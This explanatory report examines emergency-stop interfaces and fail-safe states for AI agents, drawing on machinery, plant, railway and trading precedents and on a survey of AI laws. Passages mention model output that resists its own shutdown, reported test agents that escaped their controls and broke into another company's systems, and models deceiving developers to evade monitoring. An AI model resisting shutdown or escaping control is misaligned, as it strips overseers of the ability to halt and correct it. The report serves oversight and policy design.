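# Emergency-stop interfaces and fail-safe states for AI agents: what a mandatory safety baseline might require

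## What a stop interface and a safe state are

A stop interface for an AI agent is a documented control, usually an API (a channel through which one program sends commands to another), that lets an authorised person or organisation slow, pause or halt the agent. A safe state is a defined condition in which a halted or failed agent does no further harm and people can leave it unattended. Industrial machines and trains have long had equivalents of both, and the law in many markets requires them. The proposed baseline would require every AI agent within the law's scope to respond to a stop command sent through a known interface, and to enter a defined safe state whenever the agent, or something it depends on, fails.

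An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez describes a range of human involvement, from software that only proposes actions for a human to approve to systems that run continuously unless a human overrides them. Systems that run continuously are the hardest to stop.

Most public debate uses the phrase "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) defines it broadly, as a means of rapidly shutting down a process that an organisation believes is contributing to an ongoing harm. An agent has several parts, often on different firms' computers, and a stop can act on any of them, so the narrower everyday picture of one switch with two positions fits it badly.

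### The parts of an agent

Suppose a shop uses an agent to reorder its stock. The agent reads the inventory, compares suppliers' prices, places orders and emails suppliers about late deliveries.

The agent is built around a model, which takes in and produces text but has no direct access to the inventory or anything else. The agent program, ordinary software that developers often call a "harness", gives the model a set of tools, such as a database query or a supplier's order form. It also holds the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) for the shop's accounts. The program may run on a computer in the back office while the model runs on its provider's servers. The agent may also start sub-agents, say one per supplier, to collect quotes.

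In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Michael Bolin (2026) explains how these parts work together in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

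A model's output is only a request. Anthropic tells developers in *How tool use works* that its model "never runs anything on its own". The model emits a structured request, and either the customer's code or Anthropic's servers carry it out. Perez applies this to stopping an agent. If a model writes "send this email", nothing is sent until the program that holds the email account acts. Likewise, output in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect unless the program executes it. Because the program is conventional software, conventional measures will halt it. Whatever the model writes, someone can revoke a credential, close an account or cut a connection.

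This is probably the most useful fact about stopping agents, but it needs two qualifications. The first is that if the program will run any command the model writes, on the same machine that houses the stop control, the model's output can reach that control. That is a reason to put the control somewhere else, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) accordingly calls for developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. It also cites a warning from Huawei Cloud about OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs directly on the host machine with the user's permissions.

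The other qualification is that "the program" is often several programs. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, the restricted environment in which commands run, covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from other sources have to enforce their own limits. With Anthropic's models, web search and some code execution run in a separate loop on the company's servers, where one request from a customer can start several operations before an answer comes back. A customer that shuts down its own program may therefore leave a search or calculation running on another company's servers.

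### Degrees of stopping

The mildest intervention is throttling, which slows an agent without halting it. The program might allow one order an hour instead of fifty, giving someone time to see what is going on.

A pause holds the agent where it is, with its work intact, so that it can resume. This can be technically simple for the agent itself. Codex sends the model the whole conversation with every query, so the record of the task does not depend on the model's memory, and the program can pause the agent just by withholding the next query. But while the agent is paused, prices still move, logins expire, and a supplier may be waiting for a reply.

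Halting one task, such as an order for printer paper, lets the agent continue its other tasks. Halting the agent ends all its tasks. It should also end those of its sub-agents, but it may not unless the system is designed to do so. Bengio and colleagues point out that agent systems increasingly create, clone and destroy short-lived sub-agents so fast that giving each one a lasting identity is impractical. A stop command addressed to a named agent could easily miss these sub-agents.

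Withdrawing a model is a much larger step, because it affects every user and every agent that runs on it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July.

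Companies already sell some of the finer controls. Agent Kill Switch, from the Salesforce company MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. It works by blocking the credentials the agent needs, so a halted agent can no longer access anything, though its computation may still be running.

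Other lists divide the range slightly differently. Between pausing and full termination, Bengio and colleagues put isolation, in which the operator cuts the agent off from sensitive resources. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, also includes disabling a single capability and moving whatever depends on the AI system to a backup or an earlier version. The backup deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it is the only measure here that provides for the people who were relying on the stopped system.

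None of these interventions undoes what the agent has already done. Bengio and colleagues want interruptibility to include reversal. They define it as the ability of human operators to "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the mechanism. Reversal is by far the most demanding of these requirements. A stop prevents the shop's next order, but the pallets already on the lorry will still arrive.

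### When nobody gives the order

The stops described so far depend on someone noticing a problem and issuing a command. A fail-safe system needs no command because it is designed to move to its safe state by default when it loses power, signal or control. Perez gives the example of chemical plants, where a common configuration drives the process towards a safe condition if the power or signal fails.

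An agent of the kind Bolin describes is fail-safe only when the program loses its connection to the model, because no new requests arrive and the loop has nothing to execute. If the monitoring software crashes or the network path for the stop command goes down, the agent carries on placing orders and nobody can halt it, because nothing in the loop depends on either. A fail-safe design would make the agent stop in these cases too, for instance by requiring the program to renew a short-lived permission every few minutes and halt if the renewal fails. Axios describes a hardware version, proposed in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which chips would not run without a valid authorisation.

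Simple automatic limits already exist. Anthropic caps the number of rounds in its server-side loop. At the cap, the loop pauses without anyone having to judge that something is wrong. It returns the unfinished work, which the customer's program can resume by sending the conversation again. OpenAI's newer emergency procedure falls between an order and a fallback, because a human still does the pausing but pausing is the default. Axios reports that an AI monitor alerts staff to apparently dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says it aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

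Whether a person or a failure triggers the stop, the agent has to end up in a safe state. An escalator is safe once it stands still, but ending an agent's program may not be enough. A halted system leaves behind what Perez describes as tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them. The shop's agent might have an order queued for midnight on a supplier's website, a price list half updated and a rented server that bills by the hour. Machinery standards address a similar problem by distinguishing an immediate stop, which cuts the power at once, from a controlled stop, which brings the machine to rest before cutting the power. A controlled stop leaves less of an agent's work unfinished, but it also lets a misbehaving agent keep its access for longer, which may be what the person stopping it is trying to prevent.

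### Perez's four questions

Perez thinks the talk of switches has misled lawmakers. A switch is a device, whereas stopping is something institutions do, and in his account any rule about it has to answer four questions:

- What can technically be stopped, at which point, how fast, and with what collateral harm? (He calls this "technical affordances".)
- Who may stop what, under what conditions and over whose objections? ("Interruption authority".)
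- What evidence justifies a stop? ("Epistemic triggers".)
- Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting one? ("Epistemic standing".)

The question of what counts as evidence for a stop is easily confused with the question of whose knowledge is enough to justify one. Forty orders in a minute is evidence. The question about knowledge is whether a stop can rest on the word of the warehouse clerk who sees the pallets arriving or has to wait for an engineer who can read the logs.

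The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that settling one of the questions can leave the others open. Anthropic plainly had the means to cut off access, but almost everything else was in dispute. The government pointed to a demonstrated method of bypassing the model's safeguards, but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. No improvement to the switch would have settled that argument, though a switch that could distinguish users by nationality would have let a great many of them keep access.

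Perez describes a different failure in one hypothetical case, where an agent controlling a connected oven lets it overheat and the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system. The danger is obvious even without expertise, but there is no control the child can use.

The four questions fit ordered stops better than automatic ones. The designers of a fail-safe fallback settle the questions of authority and evidence in advance, so nobody's permission is needed at the moment of failure. This is much of the appeal of fallbacks, and also a reason to debate their thresholds before installing them. Perez treats the possibility that the stop itself fails as a separate problem that needs its own safeguards in addition to the four answers.

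### Why legislatures took it up

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had escaped their controls and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The German broadcaster DW presented the bill as a response to that week's events, but the draft Lieu posted is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI published its account. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an essay by Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026), cites a poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused.

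There are three views of what the law should do. The first is that every deployed agent should have a standard stop interface, regardless of who made it or how modest its job is. Much of this view's technical content comes from Bengio and colleagues, who present it as emerging good practice and call their findings exploratory. The second view, that of the House bill, would put the duty on the largest developers and let the government order a stop.

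The third is that lawmakers are focusing on the wrong measures. In an opinion piece from the University of Florida (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists argue that regulation should concentrate on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience, and that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". Computer-security practice is similar. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes the standard catalogue of software risks, recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task requires and getting human approval before any consequential action. Perez objects that neither measure halts a system that is already running.

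## How machines, plants, trains and trading systems are required to stop

Laws have long required that dangerous things can be stopped. Perez recounts that in 1893 the US Congress made interstate railroads fit brakes that let the engineer control a train's speed. The rules now differ a good deal between industries, mostly because the consequences of cutting the power differ. Cutting it stops a conveyor belt but may make a chemical reactor explode. Anyone who wants a similar duty for AI agents has to decide which of these an agent resembles.

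### The red button

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, concentrates on what the stop must do and leaves the wiring to another standard. A single human action must trigger the stop, according to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a standards seller's summary. The function must always be available and override everything else the machine is doing, but it must not interfere with other protection, such as the means of freeing a trapped person. According to the American standards body ANSI, the device can be a palm button, a rope, a bar, a handle, or a foot pedal without a cover.

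After someone presses the emergency-stop button, the stop command stays in force until a person deliberately resets it. The reset must not restart the machine, and starting again takes a separate command. Otherwise, one worker could release the button and start a press while another still has an arm in it. An agent program that resumed its queue of orders as soon as someone reset the stop would break this rule.

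How the machine comes to rest is the business of IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment. It defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* sets out for that company's robot arms:

- Category 0 removes power immediately. It suits a small conveyor, which halts almost as soon as its motor loses current.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and then removes power. A heavy spinning drum might coast for minutes without power, so its drive brakes it first.
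- Category 2 brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on. A robot arm might stop like this while holding a part, so that it can carry on from the same position.

American machine builders use the same three categories under the NFPA 79 standard, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. For AI agents, the most important restriction is that a machine may not use a category 2 stop in response to danger, as the sensor manufacturer wenglor notes in its glossary entry *Stop Category*. Pausing an agent by withholding its next query is roughly a category 2 stop, because the program still holds all its credentials. Under the machine builders' rule, such a pause would be acceptable for changing settings but not as an emergency stop.

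### How a standard acquires legal force

ISO 13850 is itself voluntary. In Europe the legal duty comes from product law, whose current text for machines is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for workplace safety. Manufacturers must use the old directive up to 19 January and the new regulation from the next day, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's accident insurers.

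The EU regulation's essential requirements set goals and leave the engineering open. A machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete stop and takes priority over the start controls. It also needs an emergency stop, unless it is hand-held or the device would not reduce the risk. Where several machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt any linked equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. Losing or regaining power or a network connection must not create a hazard. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.

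Technical detail comes from harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once a standard's reference has appeared in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows the standard gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities must assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer can choose a different design, but must then show that it meets those requirements. iTeh's *EN ISO 13850:2015* (2015) describes the European edition of the emergency-stop standard as having this status under the old directive. If the standards organisations refuse the request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same legal effect.

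The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the machine's compliance, and applies the CE mark. Most machines need no outside check before sale. The European Union applies stricter rules to listed categories with a serious potential for harm. For some of these, manufacturers may still assess themselves if they have followed harmonised standards covering every relevant requirement. For the rest, they must use a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a government. The grounds for requiring a notified body include a lack of suitable standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Both apply fairly well to AI agents. A law that copied this method would probably require outside assessment for the riskier agents at first, and allow self-assessment only once decent standards existed.

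The regulation puts prevention first but still requires emergency stops. Manufacturers must remove hazards by design where they can, then add protection against those that remain, and then warn users about whatever is left. Emergency stops must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

These rules don't cover the stock-ordering agent, because machinery must have at least one moving part, but they do cover AI that controls a machine. A control system with "self-evolving behaviour" must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine so that it stays safe. The system must also be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year. The EU's AI Act has its own stop-button clause for high-risk systems.

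### Plants that shut themselves down

A refinery holds material that is hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction, so stopping it in the wrong order can cause the release that the stop was meant to prevent. Perez describes several layers of protection: an operator responding to an alarm, then an automatic shutdown, then relief valves and physical containment. The automatic layer has sensors, a logic unit and shutdown valves, and it acts without human approval. If the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit, for example, the logic unit might close the feed valve and open a vent. IEC 61511 is the standard for these automatic systems in the process industries, and it applies the more general IEC 61508.

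Engineers usually wire the valves so that a continuous electrical signal holds them in their running position against a spring. To shut the plant down, the logic unit drops the signal. A severed cable, a blown fuse or a failed controller has the same effect, so the most common faults push the plant towards its safe state. Perez notes that this is the dominant practice and that IEC 61511 does not require it. But any loose connection can also halt production, and for some processes a sudden halt is itself dangerous.

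IEC 61508 also sets four safety integrity levels (SIL) for how reliable a protective function must be. For a function that rarely has to act, the average probability that it fails when needed must be below one in ten at SIL 1, one in a hundred at SIL 2, one in a thousand at SIL 3 and one in ten thousand at SIL 4. If a vessel's pressure passes the limit once every ten years and the shutdown fails one time in a hundred, an unprotected overpressure happens about once in a thousand years (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year). A company that can tolerate only one in ten thousand years needs a shutdown that fails a tenth as often, or another layer of protection.

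This arithmetic works for valves and relays, which wear out at rates that engineers can measure. Software fails because of mistakes rather than wear, so IEC 61508 sets rules for how developers specify, write and test it, and the rules get stricter at each higher level. For an agent, measuring how often the stop fails looks feasible. A tester could send ten thousand stop commands to the service that revokes the agent's credentials and count the failures. The calculation also needs an estimate of how often the agent will do something that calls for a stop, and nobody has data on that comparable to a vessel's pressure record.

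Two incidents that Perez recounts show how the layers can fail. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms sounded, but operators attributed the high pressure to a familiar drainage problem, and a release of toxic methyl mercaptan killed four workers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that attackers had built to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The fail-safe default worked, but the case also shows that attackers can target a stop system that runs on software.

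### Trains, and the meaning of silence

Stopping a train protects the people on board from dangers ahead but exposes them to the train behind. Railways deal with this by letting only one train at a time into each stretch of line. But if a train broke down where the fixed signals could not warn the next driver, somebody had to go back along the line to give the warning.

Perez found that the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the rear guard to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, or to a signal box if he came to one sooner. On the way he had to clip detonators to the rail at a quarter of a mile, half a mile and the far end. These were small explosive charges that the wheels of an approaching train would set off. The distances allowed for the speeds and brakes of the time, and the railway's 1933 rules kept the same distances.

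A driver who heard the bang had to stop, then go forward cautiously and look for a further signal. If there was none, he had to treat its absence as "equal to the exhibition of a Danger Signal". The rule covered cases where the guard was hurt or had not yet arrived, without anyone having to foresee them. An agent whose permission expires unless someone renews it follows the same principle.

From 1889, the British government could order railways to fit passenger trains with continuous brakes that were "self-applying", meaning they came on by themselves if the brake line failed.

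As trains got faster, the guard's walk became too long, and railways came to rely largely on track circuits instead. The signalling system passes a current through the rails to detect trains. When a crew clips a short wire from one rail to the other, the system registers the section as occupied and turns the signals protecting it to danger. Because the wire acts on the shared infrastructure, the crew can stop trains even when they can't reach the drivers or control the brakes.

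On current trains, pulling the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where people can get out safely. In 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park on the London Underground. The alarm worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that it had, and the doors stayed shut, so about thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. Much the same happened at Clapham Common ten years later. A simple lesson for stop interfaces is that whoever sends the command should get an acknowledgement, and then a report of what has actually stopped.

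### Trading systems

Algorithmic trading is the closest precedent in software. Trading firms' programs place orders faster than people can read them, and their mistakes spread to others in the market. Regulators in the United States and Europe require ways to stop these programs.

The EU's version is in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is behind every order, so that it can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest. Its compliance staff must always be in contact with somebody who can use the function, or be able to use it themselves.

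*Kill functionality* (2017), a reply by the EU market regulator ESMA to a firm's question, says that firms with several trading systems don't need one button for everything. They may combine switches with written procedures, provided that a single decision can cancel every order or any chosen subset. This wording is a useful model for AI agents because it specifies the result and lets the firm choose the method.

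Two further provisions are worth copying. Firms must test each year whether their systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Trading venues must also have their own kill function, which a firm can turn to if it loses control of its system. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a venue to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks because it technically cannot cancel them itself, if the order book fills with erroneous duplicates, or if the venue or the authorities have ordered a suspension.

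The American rule, 15c3-5, applies earlier, before an order enters the market. Brokers with direct market access must have controls that block any order that would breach a preset credit or capital limit (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), as well as orders that look erroneous or duplicated. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", according to staff guidance from the SEC, the US securities regulator, and the broker's chief executive must certify them every year.

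### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost control of one of its systems. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes that morning in detail.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the market. The company had written new code for it, which reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When orders carrying the reused setting reached that server, they activated Power Peg. The function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight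 had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function. This had in effect removed the function's stop condition, which Knight discovered only seven years later.

The server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million, or around $10 million for each minute the router ran. The loss nearly bankrupted the company, and the SEC fined it another $12 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported.

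Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and people generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff could see a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen did not display the limit, and the limit was not connected to the flow of orders. Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but none for the router, and it had no procedure for when engineers should disconnect a malfunctioning system. So the engineers tried to repair the router while it was trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

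The European kill functionality would probably not have prevented much of Knight's loss by itself. It cancels only unfilled orders, and Knight's were filling by the million while the router sent more. Knight needed a limit that blocked new orders automatically, which the American rule already required, or an engineer with clear instructions to shut the system down. Its chief executive had signed the annual certification five months earlier. The certification was defective because it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and the reviews behind it had never covered a possible router malfunction.

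Trading firms' compliance still falls short. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, reports that some firms rely on vendors' controls without understanding how they work. Britain's financial regulator checked ten trading firms against the European standard in 2025 and found weaknesses in governance, testing and deployment, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*.

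### One machine, one owner, known hazards

Many of these rules concern commands and permissions more than hardware, and they would apply to agents with little change. For example, requiring that a reset not restart anything makes as much sense for a program as for a press. The difficulties come from the assumptions behind the rules.

EU product law requires a manufacturer to sign the declaration, but the shop's agent has no obvious manufacturer because its parts come from several companies. Machinery law treats several machines arranged to work as a whole as one machine, and anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. That rule is reasonable when someone adds a new cutter to a production line. Applied literally to agents, it could make the shop a manufacturer for connecting a new supplier's order form.

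Responsibility is easier to assign in trading, where a firm answers for its algorithms even if it bought them from someone else, and every order must pass through a venue that can cancel it. An agent's actions have no such common point, because its emails, payments and file deletions go through different companies, none of which sees all of them. Railways are more like agents in that several people can stop a train and the effects have to be managed across the network, but railways have a single rule book and a control room.

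The biggest difference between these systems and AI agents may be how well their hazards can be foreseen. A manufacturer assesses a machine's risks under foreseeable conditions. A trading firm can set limits in advance because price, size and number of orders capture most of what can go wrong. Perez observes that each of the older engineering regimes developed around a concrete technology in a single domain, which made the technology governable, whereas AI spreads across domains. He is right about general-purpose assistants, since it is hard to say what a limit would count for an assistant with access to somebody's email, files and bank account. The point is weaker for narrow agents. The shop's agent places orders with known suppliers, so a cap on spending and on orders per hour would cover much of the danger, as it does for a trading algorithm.

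## What laws, standards and company policies require today

EU law requires an emergency stop on most machines, but none of the forty AI laws, standards and policies that Perez surveyed in 2026 requires a stop control on every AI agent. The survey covered AI laws from the United States, the EU, China, South Korea and Vietnam, international principles, technical standards, and the safety policies of large AI companies. It left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only ban a type of output. Perez counted a provision if it let someone order a halt to a system or service, or obliged someone to carry out a halt or make one possible. He did not count provisions for suspending a single user's account.

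### Seven of forty

Seven of the forty instruments contain a binding provision of this kind. That ratio slightly understates how common such provisions are in law, because the forty include thirteen similar American state laws on companion chatbots and nine technical standards or corporate commitments, which rarely bind anyone. Without those, the count is seven of eighteen.

Only three of the seven provide for stopping an AI system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and the older of two Korean laws. The other four provide for suspending a service, blocking a flow of content or ending a customer's licence.

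| Law | What triggers the stop | Who acts | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act (2024) | The overseer's or deployer's own judgement | The deployer and its staff | The system in use |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | A serious incident | The developer or provider, or a state agency | The system |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (2020) | Imminent harm to life or body | The firm, at a government agency's request | The system |
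| Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation | The firm, on the minister's order | The firm's offering of the system |
| China, Generative AI Measures (2023) | Illegal content, or refusal to correct a violation | The provider, or regulators | The content, or the service |
| China, Human-like AI Measures (2026) | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a violation | The provider, or regulators | The service |
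| California, AI Transparency Act (2024) | A licensee disables the labelling of AI content | The provider | That licensee's use |

The seven AI instruments in the survey omit much of what the machinery rules settle, such as how to restart after a stop. None specifies who may put a stopped system back into service, or on what evidence. None sets the order in which to shut things down, defines a safe state, or provides for halting an agent in several places at once.

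### The European Union's stop button

The AI Act's stop clause applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI in certain products regulated by other EU safety laws, and AI for sensitive uses in eight areas, which the law firm Cuatrecasas lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The clause therefore covers an agent that screens a shop's job applicants but not one that reorders its stock.

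General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), issued in May, a general-purpose system could count as high-risk unless its documentation consistently limits or excludes high-risk uses. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion that could cover chatbots and agents. Whether an assistant needs a stop control may therefore depend on how carefully its provider words that documentation. The guidelines deal only with classification, and the Commission has yet to issue guidance on how to meet the requirements.

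For systems that do qualify, the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build the measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out, so a written procedure for revoking the agent's credentials might be enough.

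Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, takes a similar view in its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which interprets the clause as requiring a mechanism for deactivating the system, a procedure for doing so, or both. The passage on interruption does not define a safe state, even though one of the guideline's two running examples is a smart insulin pump, which could harm a patient by stopping as well as by continuing to run.

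The Act also requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems on the basis of the provider's instructions, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. An employer that notices its recruiting agent rejects nearly everyone over fifty would have to stop using it, but the same product would keep running for every other customer. Perez also objects that the provider writes the instructions that guide the deployer's monitoring, and that the deployer gets no independent means of finding problems.

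No public authority may stop an AI system directly. National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, and the EU AI Act's definition of a recall includes disabling the system's use. But the company may have up to 15 working days to comply, far longer than the 45 minutes in which Knight Capital lost $460 million.

Responsibility can also move away from the company with the most control. A business that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, legally becomes its provider and must supply the stop control. The company that trained the model may still be running it on its own servers. Perez points out that the original company must then give the new provider information and technical access to show compliance, but this duty does not explicitly cover stopping the system.

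### When the European duties start

Neither the stop-button requirement nor the deployer's duty to suspend use applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Under the original schedule, every part of the Act would have applied by 2 August 2027. The EU attributed the delay partly to late technical standards and partly to national governments' slow progress in setting up supervisory and assessment arrangements.

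Perez counted enacted laws, whether or not they were in force. In December 2026, the Korean and Vietnamese laws are the only ones in force that provide for stopping a running system.

Many European systems will be exempt from the duty even after it starts. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so a recruiting agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could run for years without a stop control. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Developers update agents so often that many will probably lose the exemption, but that depends on what regulators count as a significant change.

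The Omnibus also took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the changes, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These include human oversight, so a robot with an AI controller should eventually have to meet both the emergency-stop rules for machines and something like the AI Act's oversight clause.

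### Withdrawing a whole model

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act, already in force, allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It applies to the general-purpose models on which companies build agents. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026, but in an FAQ it describes technical dialogue with companies as its AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal measures for cases where dialogue is not enough. Starting with dialogue is reasonable when a risk assessment is poorly documented, but it would be slow if an agent were deleting files. A withdrawal would also affect every other customer, as with Fable 5.

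Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models have promised to take similar steps themselves if they judge a model's systemic risks unacceptable. The code lists losing the ability to shut down a model as one such risk. But Perez notes that each company decides for itself whether its model's risks are unacceptable.

### Vietnam, Korea and China

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, goes furthest in assigning responsibility. When a serious incident occurs, Article 12 requires developers and providers to promptly fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and to notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help resolve it. State agencies can order a suspension or recall "when necessary", whether or not the company has failed in its duties. However, Perez lists no Vietnamese duty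 to build in a stop control beforehand. The EU will require such a control but give no official the authority to use it.

Vietnam also has a temporary preventive power. Systems that were already running when the law took effect have a year to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. During that period, the state can have them suspended or shut down if it decides that they risk causing serious harm. After that, the state's remaining power applies only after a serious incident.

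South Korea's emergency shutdown provision dates from 2020 and is part of a general law on digital services. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown when necessary to prevent "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. This threshold is sensible for a robot or a medical system, but it might not have covered the intrusion into Hugging Face, which threatened data and computers.

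The Korean provision is also weak because the science and technology minister may recommend that companies have an emergency shutdown but cannot require it, so a company could be asked to activate a shutdown it does not have. Perez doubts that the system would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the central government with no dedicated organisation to support it. The country's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions the shutdown only in a clause on funding research into how to implement it.

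South Korea's government is updating its AI security guidance because companies are deploying agents that work with little human supervision, Wang (2026) reported in September in *South Korea updates AI safeguards as Microsoft sets shutdown rules*.

China's most recent stop provisions took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that interact with people in a human-like way. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop the service, and must store the relevant records. This is the only rule in Perez's survey that covers what to preserve after a stop. Providers must also set security requirements for shutdown in advance and tell users before the service ends. Regulators can order a provider to stop the service if it refuses to correct violations or if the circumstances are serious, and can fine it up to 200,000 yuan if people are harmed.

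These rules would be a reasonable template for a customer-facing agent, but they would not cover one that works internally in a company's purchasing department. China's 2023 measures on generative AI also fit such an agent poorly because they mainly address illegal content. Providers must stop generating and transmitting this content, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider won't make corrections.

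### American laws ask for reports

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report critical safety incidents. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts as one if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York, where the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

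The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Neither law gives anyone the power to halt a model, even if a report shows that it is evading its developer's controls. Perez adds that neither law specifies what the recipient should do with a report or ensures that it has the expertise to act on one.

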